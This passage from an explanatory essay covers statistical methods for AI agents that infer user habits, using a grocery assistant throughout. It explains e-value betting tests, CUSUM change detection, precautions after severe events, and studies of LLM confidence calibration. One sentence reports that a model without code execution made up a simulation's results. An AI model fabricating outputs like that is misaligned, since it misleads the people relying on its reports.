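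An assistant would naturally check for a habit after every order. Repeated checks, however, raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. A test designed for a 5% rate achieves it only if the assistant fixes the amount of data in advance and checks once. If it checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

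Testing by betting avoids the problem. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the user has no habit and orders on only 20% of Mondays. The bet multiplies the money by 4.5 if the user orders and by 0.125 if they don't. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. A large profit is therefore evidence against the claim.

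The money is an e-value, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. To keep false alarms to 1%, the assistant waits until the gambler has $100:

| Monday | Order? | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4.5 | $4.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.5 | $20.25 |
| 3 | No | 0.125 | $2.53 |
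| 4 | Yes | 4.5 | $11.39 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.5 | $51.26 |
| 6 | Yes | 4.5 | $230.66 |

The money passes $100 on the sixth Monday, and it doesn't matter that the assistant checked the total every week. Suppose it bet $1 against each of 1,000 users who have no habit, and stopped each bet as soon as it reached $100. The bets are fair, so no stopping rule can raise the expected total above the original $1,000. Ten bets at $100 would account for all of that, so on average at most ten of the 1,000 users can trigger a false alarm. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) states the general rule that stopping when the money first reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, for any betting strategy that sets each bet before seeing the result. The paper then looks for strategies that take account of how long the test takes, since the usual ones aim for fast growth in the long run. The length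 of the test matters for a grocery assistant too, because confirming a habit after a year is of little use.

E-values can also account for a search over several patterns. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, so the assistant can split its dollar equally among the seven weekdays. If the user orders on two Mondays and on no other day, a full dollar bet on Monday would have grown to $20.25 and a dollar bet on any other day would have shrunk to almost nothing, so the average is $2.91. The average passes $20, the level for a 5% false-alarm rate, after four Mondays, while the Monday bet alone passes it after two.

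Passing the test doesn't by itself make the habit probable. If 100 of 1,000 users have the habit, 81 of them will order on two given Mondays, and so will 36 of the 900 without it. The test stays within its false-alarm limit, since only 4% of users without a habit pass, but those 36 are 31% of everyone who passes. The limit is most useful when nobody trusts the prior. With a trusted prior, the assistant can multiply the prior odds by the money to get the odds of a habit, because the multipliers here are the same 4.5 and one eighth as before. To reach the 97.5% threshold from a 10% prior, it needs $351.

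The guarantee depends on the 20% figure. If the user actually orders on 40% of Mondays for no particular reason, the average multiplier is nearly 1.9 and the bet is no longer fair. Most such bets still shrink to almost nothing, but about one in ten reaches $100 at some point, roughly ten times the guaranteed false-alarm rate. Where it can, the assistant should use the user's orders on other days of the week to estimate how often they would order without a habit, and set the estimate somewhat high if in doubt.

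### Noticing that a rule has stopped holding

After 20 Monday orders in a row, the odds in favour of a habit are over a trillion to one. If the user then changes jobs and starts shopping on Saturdays, and the assistant keeps dividing the odds by 8 for each missed Monday, they won't fall below even until the 14th. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a user either always had the habit or never did.

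For change detection, the assistant instead tests whether the habit has recently ended, by reversing the bet. Each missed Monday now multiplies a running score by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and each order multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Whenever the score falls below 1, the assistant resets it to 1. Without the reset, twenty good weeks would push the score so low that it would take many misses to bring it back to 1. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", because they usually add logarithms instead of multiplying.

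One miss raises the score to 8, and two orders after it bring the score back to 1. Two misses in a row raise it to 64, which is above the alarm level of 50 and sets off the alarm. While the habit lasts, the user will skip two Mondays in a row about once in 110 weeks, so the assistant will raise a false alarm roughly every two years. When the habit ends, the assistant will notice after about three Mondays. A higher alarm level would mean fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and the same costs *B* and *C* should determine which level to use.

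The alarm doesn't distinguish between a user who has dropped a habit and one who is on holiday for two weeks. An and colleagues propose that an assistant should go back to suggesting or asking when an established pattern becomes unreliable. This suits the case well because the record of past orders stays unchanged. A tool that suddenly starts failing needs similar treatment, as the tests with reversed rewards showed.

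An assistant needs new evidence to detect that a habit has changed, and it gets hardly any when it places the orders itself, so its rule for ordering needs an expiry date. Suppose 2% of habits end each week and the user never reacts to the automatic orders. A habit that was 98% probable after four Mondays is only 83% probable eight weeks later, just below the level at which placing a cancellable order is better than suggesting one. The assistant should then suggest an order instead of placing one, or ask whether the arrangement still suits the user. The rule can last much longer for a habit that seldom changes, such as buying a particular brand of cat food.

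### After one severe event

So far, a single event has had only a small effect on the assistant. But sometimes one event justifies a strong, immediate reaction.

The risk of irreversible harm can justify acting on an apparent regularity that is probably false. Suppose a user reports a rash after eating a new sauce that the assistant ordered. One user in a thousand is allergic to something in the sauce, and an allergic user is 20 times as likely as anyone else to make such a report. The report raises the probability of an allergy from 0.1% to about 2%, so the user almost certainly isn't allergic. But suppose that leaving the sauce out of the next order is a loss of 1 unit if the user isn't allergic and a gain of 200 units if they are. Leaving it out is then better whenever the probability of an allergy is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The report raises the probability past that threshold, so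 the assistant now has reason to leave the sauce out.

What the assistant does has changed completely, while what it should believe has hardly changed. If it confuses the two and records "allergic to sesame", later sessions will treat a 2% possibility as a fact, remove other foods and perhaps mention the allergy to a restaurant. A better entry would be:

> The user reported a rash after eating the new sauce. The cause is unknown and an allergy is unlikely, so do not record one. With the next order, ask whether the user has eaten the sauce before without trouble, and leave it out until they answer.

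A precaution needs an end condition because it prevents the observations that would show it was unnecessary. If the user never eats the sauce again, no later meal can provide evidence against the allergy, which is another case of the hot stove effect. The evidence has to come from another source, such as the user's answer.

A known mechanism justifies a lasting change as well as a precaution. Suppose an agent deletes a user's whole photo library because a command treated a blank folder name as "all folders". The code shows that this will happen whenever the name is blank, and only then. One case is therefore enough to justify a firm, narrow rule that the agent must check that the folder name isn't blank before deleting anything. Without knowing the mechanism, the developer could only have taken away the agent's permission to delete files until someone had read the log.

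A diagnostic error message, such as a notice that a service has closed, can also settle the matter alone.

Systems that only count failures treat minor and serious ones alike. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records how well each of an agent's skills, or reusable sets of instructions, has worked. The program repairs a skill when the same kind of failure has occurred twice, and retires it after at least three failures if its estimated success rate is below 45%. This is sensible for ordinary faults, since a single missing file may be an accident. However, the rule ignores how much damage a failure does, so a skill that deleted a customer's database once would stay in use, just like one that misplaced a file. A developer could add a rule that suspends any skill after irreversible harm, whatever its record.

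### Whether stated confidence follows the evidence

Applying any of these thresholds requires a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. Recent studies reach different conclusions about how reliable the answer is, mainly because they test different kinds of uncertainty.

Models' confidence responds to the strength of the evidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that confidence in medical cases was highest when the evidence was strong and clear, lower when it was moderate, and lowest when the case was ambiguous and information was missing. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model was more confident in the correct one about 87% of the time. But the format of the prompt also affected its confidence, which it shouldn't.

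Ranking conclusions by how likely they are to be true is easier than estimating each one's probability, and a threshold for acting depends on the probability. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population figures, such as how common an illness is, and their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found that ranges meant to be right 99% of the time were right 65% of the time on questions that call for rough estimates. *BAS* (2026) found that the best models gave reliable confidence estimates on multiple-choice medical questions but were severely overconfident on harder tasks.

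These three studies are about what a model knows about the world, so they don't show whether it can give twenty observations more weight than two. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test this better in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, and put the starting probabilities, the exact chances of each result and the results so far into the prompt. The model had to state the probability of each class, and a program calculated the correct answer.

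After a few experiments, models that had to answer immediately put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal experimenter did. The newer ones often picked the right class but were overconfident or underconfident. When Filbry and colleagues let three newer open models reason first, the models' stated probabilities were close to exact however many results the prompt contained, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal experimenter. An assistant that can reason should therefore easily do the Monday calculation if it is given the 10%, the 0.9 and the 0.2.

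The proviso matters because real logs don't include these figures. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. This is compatible with the earlier result because reasoning helps a model work out what the given numbers imply, but can't supply a missing base rate. Gupta and colleagues likewise traced most of their models' errors on coin flips to poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating.

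*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates approximately followed Bayes' rule at first but drifted away from it as an interaction went on. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, most sets of answers were inconsistent, for instance because they gave the whole a lower probability than one of its parts. Contradictions were rarer within a single chat, occurring in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for Gemma. An assistant that asks a fresh session for its confidence every Monday therefore can't assume that last week's 70% and this week's 80% are on the same scale.

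A developer can test directly whether a model accounts for sample size. The developer tells the model that a user ordered on 3 of 4 Mondays, or on 30 of 40, and asks for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the user's true rate. The exact method from the first section gives 19% to 99% for the short record and 59% to 87% for the long one. A model that gives similar ranges for both records is using the proportion and neglecting the count, as people do.

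### Prompts and outside calculation

Bini and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This made the answers only modestly more rational, and versions of the prompt that added useful information didn't reduce the models' biases.

Correcting the numbers afterwards works better. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, which compares a model's past ranges with the true answers and widens new ranges by however much the old ones fell short. After this correction, ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time did so. The method needs past cases that resemble the new ones and have known answers. A new assistant with one user lacks such cases, whereas a shop with thousands of customers can check how often people it rated 70% likely to order on a Monday did so.

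Having the model write or call a program for the calculation is safer still. Filbry and colleagues made a harder version of their protein task that requires simulation because no formula solves it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it made up the simulation's results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Wu and colleagues' program goes further and keeps the counts outside the model. They compared its smoothed estimates of success rates with raw rates, where one failure in one try means a rate of zero. On 40 financial tasks, two DeepSeek models each solved 28 with the smoothed estimates, compared with 15 and 18 with raw rates. This probably overstates the benefit of better statistics, because many of the raw-rate runs stopped before producing a valid answer. In different agent software, one model solved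 21 tasks with either method, and the other solved 26 with smoothed estimates and 23 with raw rates.

In the grocery assistant, the model could reasonably propose the rule and describe when it applies, while ordinary code counts the Mondays, updates the odds and compares the result with the thresholds. The result depends on the inputs. If users without the habit order on 40% of Mondays instead of 20%, two orders raise the probability of a habit to 36% instead of 69%. Developers should therefore be able to see and change every figure in the calculation, which is hard to arrange when the model outputs only a phrase such as "fairly confident".
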